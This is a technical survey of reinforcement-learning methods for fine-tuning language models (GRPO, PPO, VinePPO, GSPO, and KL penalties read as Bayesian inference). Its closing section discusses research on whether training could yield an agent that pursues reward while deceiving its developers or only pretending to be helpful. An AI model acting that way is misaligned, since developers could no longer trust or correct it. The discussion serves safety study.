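On GSM8K, the version that uses both kinds of response stays within two points of GRPO. The result holds for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which reached 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with the filtered method. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that training only on correct samples was competitive with GRPO and PPO.

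GSM8K is probably too easy a test, though. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for mathematics, scored 0.07% on it before training and over 80% after. The model could very likely do grade-school math already, so much of the gain may come from learning to put answers in the expected format. Training only on incorrect responses matched GRPO on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown.

The two methods' scores match less closely in the harder comparisons. On Countdown with the 1.5B model, the filtered method trailed GRPO by 5.5 points. Samineni and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where GRPO scored 34.0% and the filtered method 49.4%. They describe the filtered method's score as slightly higher, but a gap of about 15 points is large for methods that are supposed to be equivalent. They report a single score for each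 setting, so it's difficult to tell which gaps are noise.

### Supervised learning or REINFORCE?

If the reward r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the filtered method's fixed weights of 0.5 and −0.5 equal r − 0.5, so the method is REINFORCE with a baseline of one half. Training only on correct responses uses a baseline of 0, and training only on incorrect ones uses a baseline of 1. Ignoring the division by length, all three versions update the model in the same direction on average for each prompt. Discarding groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect changes only how much each prompt counts.

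The reduction to supervised learning is correct, but supervised learning with signed weights on fresh samples from the current policy is also REINFORCE. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, but here the data change whenever the model does.

The closest thing to a published reply is Chaudhry's *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which tests how much the fresh samples matter. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems, using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which imitates the correct responses from a single round of sampling. With the same 73 prompts and the same verifier, GRPO reached 77.8% and the single-round method 66.9%, about the same as the base model's 67.3%. The single-round method scored lower even with a 27-run hyperparameter search, which GRPO did not get.

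Drawing new samples from the current policy three times brought the fine-tuned model to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times and also learned from failures, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences accounts for the rest. The experiment covers only one model and one family of tasks, but it suggests that "GRPO is just supervised fine-tuning" is misleading if readers take it to mean training on a fixed set of good answers.

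The assumption of uniform credit is part of GRPO, not the token-level MDP. PPO uses the same states and final reward but does not spread the credit evenly. Yang and colleagues also describe later work that refines GRPO's uniform credit. Training code does not always follow one model. Lambert notes that many GRPO implementations combine a response-level advantage with a separate KL term for each token.

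The KL penalty is one of the two terms that the reduction drops. Removing it made little difference to three of the four GRPO scores in the table and raised the fourth by 4.7 points, but its coefficient was only 0.001. The reduction doesn't describe a run with a strong penalty, which has a different objective.

Clipping has no effect if the algorithm makes one update per batch, as in the *DeepSeekMath* run, because every ratio is then 1. With more updates, it can matter a great deal. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with and without clipping. Clipping affected only about 1% of the ratios, but when they used a plain policy gradient without it, the model degenerated into trivial outputs that earned a reward for correct formatting. Ordinary clipping does not guarantee stability, since GRPO still collapsed with it in the same experiments.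 Samineni and colleagues describe the filtered method as using clipping too, so their scores do not show that clipping can be dropped.

### Why responses grow longer

Reasoning models often write longer responses as training proceeds, and DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the factor 1/|yᵢ| in the GRPO objective. If an incorrect response has an advantage of −0.5, each token gets a weight of −0.005 when the response has 100 tokens and −0.0005 when it has 1,000. The objective therefore discourages each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. Among correct responses, it favors short ones, because their tokens get larger positive weights.

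On Countdown with the 1.5B model, incorrect responses became much longer under GRPO and under the filtered method that uses both correct and incorrect responses. Lengths stayed roughly level when training used only correct responses. These results fit what the account predicts for incorrect responses. But correct responses also grew slightly under GRPO, and the account predicts that they should shrink.

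This bias comes from dividing by length, not from uniform credit itself. The response-level gradient gives every token the full weight r − b without that division, and it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. Zheng and colleagues found that adding the division left training stable but lowered performance.

The division cannot be the whole explanation either. Chaudhry used a version of GRPO that weights all tokens in a batch equally, and the responses still grew longer. After the model was trained on prompts of mixed difficulty, 8.7% of its test responses hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, compared with 4.3% for the base model. Longer reasoning may have earned more reward on those problems.

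### What the bandit model leaves out

Value networks and potential-based shaping have no meaning in the bandit model, because it has no partial responses to value and no separate tokens to move reward between.

A standard bandit also treats its arms as unrelated, but a language model's responses are related. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues that a policy over whole sentences doesn't capture the token-by-token nature of generation. The gradient equality answers this objection only if both models use the same network. Suppose instead that each of the four responses had its own adjustable score, and training made one small update after sampling AB. The log-probability of BB would fall by 0.038 times the step size. If the adjustable scores belong to individual tokens, the same update makes A a more likely opening. BB, the best response, opens with B, so its log-probability falls by 0.179 times the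 step size, nearly five times as much.

Prompts are connected through the network's weights as well. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built an experiment as close to a bandit as they could, with one training problem, one response per round, and the raw reward as the training signal. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from solving its single GSM8K problem about 10% of the time to solving it every time in around 200 rounds. Bandit theory predicts that sort of success, but it doesn't predict the accompanying rise in accuracy on the MATH test set, from about 2% to about 40%.

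Some of that improvement may again be formatting. In Chaudhry's experiments, rewarding the model just for stating a final answer raised its accuracy on sampled responses from 42.5% to 60.3%. But the effect of training on one prompt on performance on others also varied between language models, and a bandit model gives no way to predict how. An OLMo model of similar size learned its training problem just as well, but its test accuracy did not improve. When Hu and colleagues trained the Llama or Qwen model on a problem it initially solved less than 5% of the time, the model still learned the problem, but its test accuracy rose and then fell below its starting point.

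When Hu and colleagues changed the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0, the Llama and Qwen models failed to learn even the training problem. Bandit theory doesn't predict this either, since adding a constant to every reward changes neither the best arm nor the expected gradient. The models probably failed because a positive reward makes a particular good response more probable, while a negative reward only moves probability from a bad response to the other 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, almost all of which are also bad.

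## Does token-level credit change what training achieves?

The token-level MDP and the contextual bandit give the same expected update when responses are sampled from the current policy. Token-level credit can therefore help mainly by making the update less noisy, and it can do harm if the value estimates it uses are wrong. Experimental results are mixed, partly because response lengths range from a few dozen tokens to many thousands.

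### Early results favoured whole responses

Ahmadian and colleagues ran a well-known comparison in early 2024, when much of the work on language models still used reward models and short responses. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to give helpful and harmless replies in dialogues. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

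| Method | Unit of action | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with value network | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The cleanest comparison is between REINFORCE and the policy gradient with a value network, since both use the actual rewards and neither uses clipping. The policy gradient subtracts a learned value for each partial response, while REINFORCE subtracts a running average of all rewards. REINFORCE did better by 0.3 to 3 points without needing a value network. RLOO did better than both, but it used more samples per prompt and a separate baseline for each prompt, so its lead is weak evidence about the unit of action.

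PPO's low scores probably owe a lot to the way it estimates advantages. Its usual method, Generalized Advantage Estimation, starts from the change in value at each token,

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up the changes from token t onward with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, the advantage is the actual reward minus V(sₜ), because the intermediate values cancel. With λ = 0, it is the predicted change from one token. A lower λ reduces noise but makes the update depend more on the value network's predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 with the Llama model, and the reward fell with each reduction in λ. They argue that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so there is too little noise to justify accepting the value network's errors.

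### Fresh rollouts from partial responses

A value network could fail to help because partial responses have no useful values, or because the network estimates them badly. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, separated these explanations by replacing the network with direct sampling. A program can feed any partial response back to a language model and let it continue, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning. VinePPO samples K continuations from a state s and averages their rewards:

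V(s) ≈ (1/K) Σ R(continuation k)

The change in this estimate over a reasoning step becomes the advantage of every token in the step. The estimate is unbiased for any K, but it can be noisy. In the four-response example, continuations from B have a mean reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging nine of them, VinePPO's default, gives a standard error of 0.2, as large as the value being estimated.

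Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and GSM8K. They tuned the settings for PPO, then changed only the value estimates to get VinePPO. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO, with a wider gap on MATH, the harder dataset. It matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the updates with the smaller model and about a third with the larger one. Each update took up to five times as long with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger, but the total time to match PPO's best accuracy still fell by factors of 3.0 and 1.5, respectively.

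The researchers also checked PPO's value network against near-exact values from 256 continuations per step. For the 7B model on MATH, the share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose to only about 65%, while estimates from nine continuations reached 70–90%. For most of training, the network was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same point. Yet it explained 70–90% of the variance in rewards, which is normally a sign of a well-trained value network. A network can probably reach that figure by predicting which problems are easy, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

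The average of nine continuations, each with a reward of 0 or 1, is always a multiple of 1/9, so it never comes within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. For these estimates to be accurate 70–90% of the time, most partial responses must already be close to certain success or certain failure. This fits another finding of Kazemnejad and colleagues, that most steps have little or no advantage. The useful information in prefix values seems to be in a few decisive steps.

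### Repairing the value network for long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so rollouts take more compute and values are harder to learn. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that ordinary PPO failed on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Responses became much shorter soon after training began, and the model scored only 5.6% on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in the value network.

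One fault comes from its starting point. Developers often initialise the value network from a reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The predicted value then climbs as the response gets longer, whatever its content. This inflates the advantages of early tokens most, and the model drifts towards short responses. Yuan and colleagues fixed this by training the value network on responses from the fixed starting policy before any policy updates. (PPO's replies in the 2024 Llama experiment averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, so a milder form of the problem may have affected that comparison too.)

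The other fault comes from λ. At the usual 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If the value network's training targets use that λ, the network learns the values of early text almost entirely from other predicted values, which may be wrong. The repaired algorithm, VC-PPO, uses λ = 1 to train the value network and a lower λ to update the policy.

With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME and GRPO scored 35.8%. At 16,000 tokens, the scores were 48.8% and 38.9%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on science questions and programming, so VC-PPO's advantage was largely limited to mathematics, which made up most of the training data.

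Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the value network's at 1. AIME accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. This is probably the best evidence that prefix values contain usable information. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct weight for tokens more than 100 places from the end, so nearly all the credit in long responses came from the value network's predictions, and the model still beat GRPO. It did worse than GRPO at λ = 1, where the network supplies only a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite ordering, with λ = 1 best. Both results can be right for their settings, because the final reward is a noisier measure of any one token's contribution in longer responses, and a better value network makes more reliable predictions.

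Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method and raised the score on the 2024 AIME to 60%, with 60–61% in each of three runs. DAPO, an improved relative of GRPO without a value network, scored 50% from the same base model. One addition sets the policy's λ according to the response's length ℓ,

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 ℓ)

which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The researchers then removed one component at a time.

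| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for values and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

A badly trained value network was much worse than none, but VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO overstates the benefit of a good one. VAPO also imitates correct responses through an added loss that is not part of DAPO, and without that loss the lead shrinks to 4 points. That is little more than one problem on a 30-problem test, although each score is an average over 32 attempts at each problem.

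### Moving the reward to earlier tokens

Token-level credit can also come from the rewards themselves. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024, revised in 2025) gives a theoretical argument that token rewards can reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. Suppose the vocabulary has A tokens, responses have H tokens, and each token's reward is its log-probability under an ideal policy π\*. Suppose also that some response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ) under π\*. A learner that observes only total rewards may have to try all A^H responses to find the best one. With token rewards, it needs at most A^min(ξ+1, H) tries, because it can add up the rewards along a response to get the probability of each prefix. Once a prefix's probability falls below A^(−ξ), the learner can rule out every response that starts with it. With a two-token vocabulary, three-token responses and ξ = 1, the bound falls from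 eight tries to four.

The learner with token rewards has a large advantage here, because it observes the ideal policy's own log-probabilities. The proof shows that this extra information helps, but not that a token-level learner does better with the same information. The count also ignores what the base model has already learned. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and ξ = 1, the improved bound is still about 16 billion responses.

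The experiments are more persuasive. The algorithm, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model and uses its log-ratio at each token as a token reward. It then adds a reward model's score at the last token and optimises the total with PPO. Starting from Llama-3-8B, RTO scored 27.0 on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for length, compared with 19.5 for ordinary PPO. The researchers then varied where in each response the reward was given, while keeping the response's total reward the same.

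| When the model receives the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| At the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |

These three versions differ only by potential-based shaping, so they have the same optimal policy, but training them produced different results. In another run, the researchers subtracted the DPO model's total from the last token's reward, so that each response's total reward equaled the reward model's score. This version scored 27.5 and 19.2, so most of the gain remained without the DPO model's effect on the objective. RTO also matched PPO's AlpacaEval performance with about an eighth of the data.

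The DPO model seems to help PPO in much the same way as value pretraining does in VC-PPO, by providing a reasonable estimate, from the start of training, of how well a partial response is going. The experiments all use PPO, though, so they don't show that RLOO or GRPO would gain as much from the same rewards.

Process rewards are harder to obtain for open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, because nobody has a list of correct steps. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extracts them from a language model that judges complete responses. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, decides whether a response meets a criterion. For each token, the method computes gₜ, the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to eₜ, the vector that represents the token inside the network. A softmax turns the products gₜ · eₜ into shares αₜ that add up to 1, and each token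 receives αₜ times the response's reward.

On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.9 with these token rewards and 65.9 with GRPO and response-level rewards. A stronger response-level method, RuscaRL, scored 67.0. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the token rewards beat RuscaRL by 1.1 points on ResearchQA and by 3.8 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

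These gains are hard to attribute to better credit assignment alone. The algorithm credits each token only with rewards from its own position onward. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless because they can't depend on later tokens. Here they can, because the judge reads the whole response before the program divides up the reward. If a late sentence fixes a bad answer, it also raises the rewards of the tokens before it, but its own update leaves out that part of its effect. The expected update is then no longer the gradient of the response's reward, so some of the improvement may come from optimising a slightly different objective.

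### Token ratios and response ratios

With stale samples, the two models no longer give the same update, and the token-level loss that Zheng and colleagues analyse only approximates the response-level one. With token ratios of 1 + δₜ, one more term of the expansion makes the error visible:

Π (1 + δₜ) = 1 + Σ δₜ + Σ(s<t) δₛ δₜ + …

The approximation drops every term after Σ δₜ. It is accurate only when the sum of the changes is small, which is a much stricter condition than each change being small. If 1,000 tokens each become 0.01% more probable, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If they each become 0.1% more probable, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.

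In practice, some tokens become more probable and others less. The ratio averages exactly 1 over the tokens that the old policy would sample after any given text, so the changes partly cancel. If a typical change is 1%, their sum is typically about 0.01 × √n for n tokens. For 1,000 tokens that is 0.3, and the approximation is still fairly good. For 32,768 tokens, the length limit in most of the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, it is 1.8, and the approximation fails. Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to large changes, because an update can change which parts of the network process a token.

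Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier tried correcting whole responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced an algorithm (GSPO) that gives each response a single ratio. As *HISPO* (2026) explains, it is the geometric mean of the response's token ratios:

sᵢ = (Π ρᵢₜ)^(1/|yᵢ|)

GSPO gives every token of the response the weight sᵢ Aᵢ, whereas GRPO gives token t the weight ρᵢₜ Aᵢ. GSPO also clips whole responses. If one token in a good 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the others stay the same, GRPO clips only that token. GSPO's ratio rises to 1.0007, which is above the GSPO paper's upper limit of 1.0004, so GSPO clips the whole response.

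GSPO works with whole responses, but it only approximates the bandit model's exact correction, which is the probability ratio of the whole response. For a response of n tokens, GSPO uses the nth root of that ratio. If 1,000 tokens each become 1% more probable, the exact ratio is about 21,000 and GSPO's is 1.01. Taking the root keeps the numbers manageable but biases the estimate, so comparing GSPO with GRPO means comparing two approximations.

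Qwen reported that GSPO was more stable and efficient than GRPO, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, and used it to train the Qwen3 series. Most of this benefit may come from clipping whole responses rather than from weighting them by the response-level ratio sᵢ. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, that kept GSPO's clipping but removed the weight. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that GSPO often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning.

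In their December 2025 paper on the first-order approximation, Zheng and colleagues returned to token-level ratios and clipping, which they found worked well enough. Once they had stabilised training, runs with fresh and stale samples reached similar peak accuracy. The choice of correction seems to have more effect on whether a run collapses than on how good the model becomes if it doesn't.

The choice of ratio is separate from the choice of how to assign credit. *Glasseek* (2026), which uses GSPO to train search agents, describes a variant that keeps the response-level ratio but lets the advantage differ between tokens. If all the tokens share one advantage, the variant is identical to ordinary GSPO.

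Diffusion language models give a stronger reason to treat the response as one action. They start from masked text and fill in tokens over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right, so the usual next-token probabilities are undefined or take a lot of computation. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a computable lower bound on the log-probability of the whole response. In a Sudoku experiment, training became unstable and collapsed when the researchers split this bound among tokens, but it was stable when they treated the response as one action. They still had to normalise the ratio by length, as GSPO does, because the raw ratio was unusable.

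Their method raised the Sudoku accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, from 15.7% to 86.0%, while the best earlier method reached 23.1%. On GSM8K the lead was smaller, 82.0% to 80.1%. The token-level MDP assumes left-to-right generation, so the bandit can be the more accurate description of models that generate text in another way.

### When values repay their cost

Prefix values carry usable information, but an estimate of them has to be good to beat the average reward of a few complete responses. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a value network and its optimiser at 112 GB, about as much as the policy needs. A faulty value network can also reduce accuracy, and in the ByteDance experiments this loss was far larger than the gain from a good one. Zheng and colleagues leave value networks out of their analysis because they found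 it difficult, perhaps impossible, to build reliable ones by a general method. VC-PPO and VAPO show that value networks can work for mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they don't establish a general method.

Rollouts avoid most of that risk, but they require more generated text as the number of steps grows. For a solution with ten equal steps, sampling nine continuations from each intermediate point takes about as much text as 40 complete responses. For a response with hundreds of steps, it would take as much as thousands of complete responses, unless the program sampled from only a few points. This makes rollouts attractive for moderately long solutions, but a value network is more attractive for very long ones. The same calculation applies to agents, where a developer can assign credit to whole turns.

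The case for spending extra compute on token-level credit is strongest when good training problems are scarce. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it generalized better from the problems it learned to solve. When responses are short and prompts are plentiful, RLOO or GRPO is probably a better use of the same compute.

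## Is fine-tuning with a KL penalty Bayesian inference?

In both the token-level MDP and the contextual bandit, the KL penalty is a deduction from the reward. In the Bayesian model, the penalty makes the base model a prior and the trained model an approximate posterior. The algebra behind this reading is short and uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about whether it makes fine-tuning Bayesian inference in any useful sense. Training code also often optimises something slightly different from what the algebra assumes.

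### From a penalty to a target

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where the average is over responses from the policy π. Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)))]

The denominator gives each response a positive weight, but the weights don't add up to 1. Let Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) be their sum. Dividing by it gives the tilted distribution,

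π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and putting Zπ\* in place of the denominator gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π\*). This divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. If the network can't represent π\* exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest divergence.

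In the four-response example with β = 1, the weights are 0.400, 1.087, 0.180 and 0.148, and Z is 1.815.

| Response | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0.40 | 0.220 | 0.005 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 0.40 | 0.599 | 0.266 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0.18 | 0.099 | 0.002 | 0 |
| BB | 2 | 0.02 | 0.081 | 0.727 | 1 |

AA and BA have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 20 to 9 for every positive β. BB starts 20 times less likely than AB and overtakes it only when β falls below 1/log 20, or about 0.33. The token-level calculation gives the same answers. Its optimal probabilities for A and then B multiply to 0.819 × 0.731 = 0.599, and its soft value at the prompt, 0.596, equals β log Z.

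### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π\* as a posterior. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O, which stands for being optimal, and set P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)). This is a valid probability only if no reward is above zero. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | O = 1) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)) / Z

which is the tilted distribution at β = 1. For other values of β, the rewards are first divided by β.

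Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example makes them all zero or negative without changing π\*. The likelihoods are then 0.135 for AA and BA, 0.368 for AB, and 1 for BB. A program could sample from the posterior by drawing responses from the base model and keeping each one with probability equal to its likelihood. It would keep about 25% of its samples, and 8.1% of those would be BB. At β = 0.25, it would keep only 2.8%, but 73% of those would be BB.

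Rejection sampling of this kind discards too many samples when good responses are rare. Variational inference instead adjusts a distribution π that is easy to sample from until it is close to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is KL(π ‖ posterior), so training with a KL penalty is variational inference with a language model as π. Korbak and colleagues like this description because it separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. If a trained model is disappointing, the cause may be a bad target or a poor approximation of a good one.

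### How Direct Preference Optimization uses the formula

Taking logarithms in the definition of π\* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

This is the equation that the token-level MDP gave for complete responses, with β log Z in place of V(x). Z would be hard to compute, because it is a sum over all possible responses, but it cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt:

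P(raters prefer y to y′) = σ(β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) − β log(π\*(y′) / π₀(y′)))

DPO's loss is the average of −log P over the raters' choices, with π\* replaced by the network being trained. In Bayesian terms, DPO fits the posterior directly to preference data. In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios are 1.404 for BB and 0.404 for AB, and their difference of 1 equals the difference in reward.

The prior can lose its influence in this fit. If every rater prefers BB to AB, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, whatever β is. The reward difference that best fits the preference data is then infinite, so no finite β can keep the policy near the base model.

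### The argument that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor formal framework for fine-tuning language models, mainly because of what happens without the KL penalty. The objective is then just the expected reward, and if one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces it every time. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would fix this. Even if one reply to a prompt is the best, developers seldom want a model that always gives that reply.

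They call this distribution collapse and point to earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied. A full distribution is useful even for tasks such as summarising a document, where they accept that only the best output seems to matter, because developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty or to combine several answers.

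Their other argument is a "double dissociation". Maximising reward without a divergence term leads to degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalised training. They conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

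The collapse argument is weaker for verifiers, because many responses can tie for the highest reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with rewards of 0 and 1, a policy that always writes the same correct answer scores no better than one that spreads its probability over all correct answers, so the unpenalised objective allows collapse but doesn't require it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to Korbak and colleagues on the cause, attributing the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. But it describes the KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully.

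The tilted distribution supports that last point. At β = 0.04 in the four-response example, the optimal policy produces AB about three times in ten billion samples and BB almost always. A penalty that small does almost nothing to preserve variety when rewards differ by 1. The double dissociation is also less convincing now, since Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models train without the penalty. Their models may lose diversity, but they still produce usable text.

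### Is the reward evidence of anything?

We can turn any bounded reward into a likelihood by subtracting its maximum and exponentiating the result, but this doesn't imply that anyone has observed anything. The variable O serves to make Bayes' rule produce the right formula, and the same construction would work for a reward that counted commas.

The Bayesian reading is literal in some cases. If the reward is the log-probability that a response is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the posterior is the base model conditioned on the response being inoffensive. With a verifier, the event to condition on is that the response passes. If a verifier accepted only AB and BB, the base model conditioned on passing would write AB 95.2% of the time and BB 4.8%. Dymetman proves that the penalised optimum approaches this distribution as β goes to zero.

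It is less clear whether fine-tuning with a reward model is Bayesian inference. The model's score differences are the log-odds of a rater's preference, so at β = 1 the tilted odds between two responses are the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. This looks like a Bayesian update, but Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the same formula as logarithmic opinion pooling, which combines probability distributions by taking a weighted geometric average. The base model's distribution gets weight 1, and a distribution built from the rewards gets weight 1/β. On this interpretation, training is a compromise between two opinions, and neither has to be evidence about the other.

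The coefficient β causes a separate problem. Halving it squares every likelihood, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice. The evidence counts four times as much at β = 0.25 as at β = 1, and 25 times as much at β = 0.04. A Bayesian would need to justify this weighting, but developers usually choose β by trying a few values. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

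They also mention a regularity they could not explain. In experiments by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the mean reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀). The tilted distribution does predict this for small updates. When β is large, the mean reward rises by about Var(r)/β and the divergence is about Var(r)/(2β²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the base model. Eliminating β gives

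gain in reward ≈ √(2 Var(r) · KL)

In the four-response example, this estimate is 0.308 at β = 1, and the true gain is 0.322. The approximation doesn't explain why the pattern should last through a long training run.

The last objection is that KL-penalised training was already part of reinforcement learning and control theory. Dymetman traces the objective to papers on optimal control from 2005 and 2007. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the equivalence with Bayesian inference a known result in "control as inference", a framework that existed before it was applied to language models. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) derives the tilted distribution from soft value functions, entirely within KL-regularised reinforcement learning. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) notes that the objective generalises maximum-entropy reinforcement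 learning, which gives a policy a bonus for staying random. The KL penalty reduces to this entropy bonus when the reference distribution is uniform.

The 2022 argument therefore works against unpenalised reward maximisation but not against reinforcement learning as a field, because the Bayesian model and the soft version of the token-level MDP have the same optimum. The Bayesian model makes it easier to see how much of that optimum comes from the base model, which matters for the most prominent safety argument built on the Bayesian model.

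### A conditioned predictor or an agent

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that a pretrained language model predicts text by modelling the world that produces it. A prompt conditions the prediction on certain text having appeared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could condition it less directly, on the response scoring well. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If it is correct, a fine-tuned model is still a predictor. The alternative they worry about most is that training produces an agent that optimises for high reward, possibly while deceiving its developers.

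If the hypothesis is true, the main safety problem is choosing a good condition. Some rewards make this fairly easy. A reward of 1 when a cat appears in an image, and 0 otherwise, corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there. A reward for beauty might instead make the model predict a more beautiful world, a particular rater's tastes, or the work of someone trying to flatter that rater. Likewise, training for helpfulness could condition the model on a helpful AI or on an AI pretending to be helpful, because both would score well. Developers who wanted something other than a predictor might also be unable to build it with current methods.

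If the hypothesis is false, choosing a better condition does not solve the problem, because an agent with its own objective could pursue that objective under any condition. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training might produce such an agent. A model that predicts people must already contain some machinery for representing goals and plans. Training might keep that machinery and discard the rest of the predictor, since predicting one helpful character doesn't require everything needed to predict the whole internet. Training might also produce an agent with a simple goal that works out what will earn reward, because such an agent could be simpler to encode than the right condition.

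Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They suggest that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make it true if the variational result held in practice. They also propose using the logarithm of a human's probability estimate as the reward, so that the likelihood has a definite meaning, or at least bounding the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution can't raise any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 72 billion at β = 0.04, so bounding the reward is a weak safeguard when β is small.

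The equivalence can't establish the hypothesis by itself, because it concerns only the probabilities of responses. Two networks could give identical probabilities to every response on the training prompts, one by predicting a helpful writer and the other by pursuing a goal, yet behave differently on new prompts. Korbak's thesis similarly distinguishes the claim that the optimum is a conditional model, which the mathematics supports, from the stronger claim that models trained in practice are best seen as conditional models.

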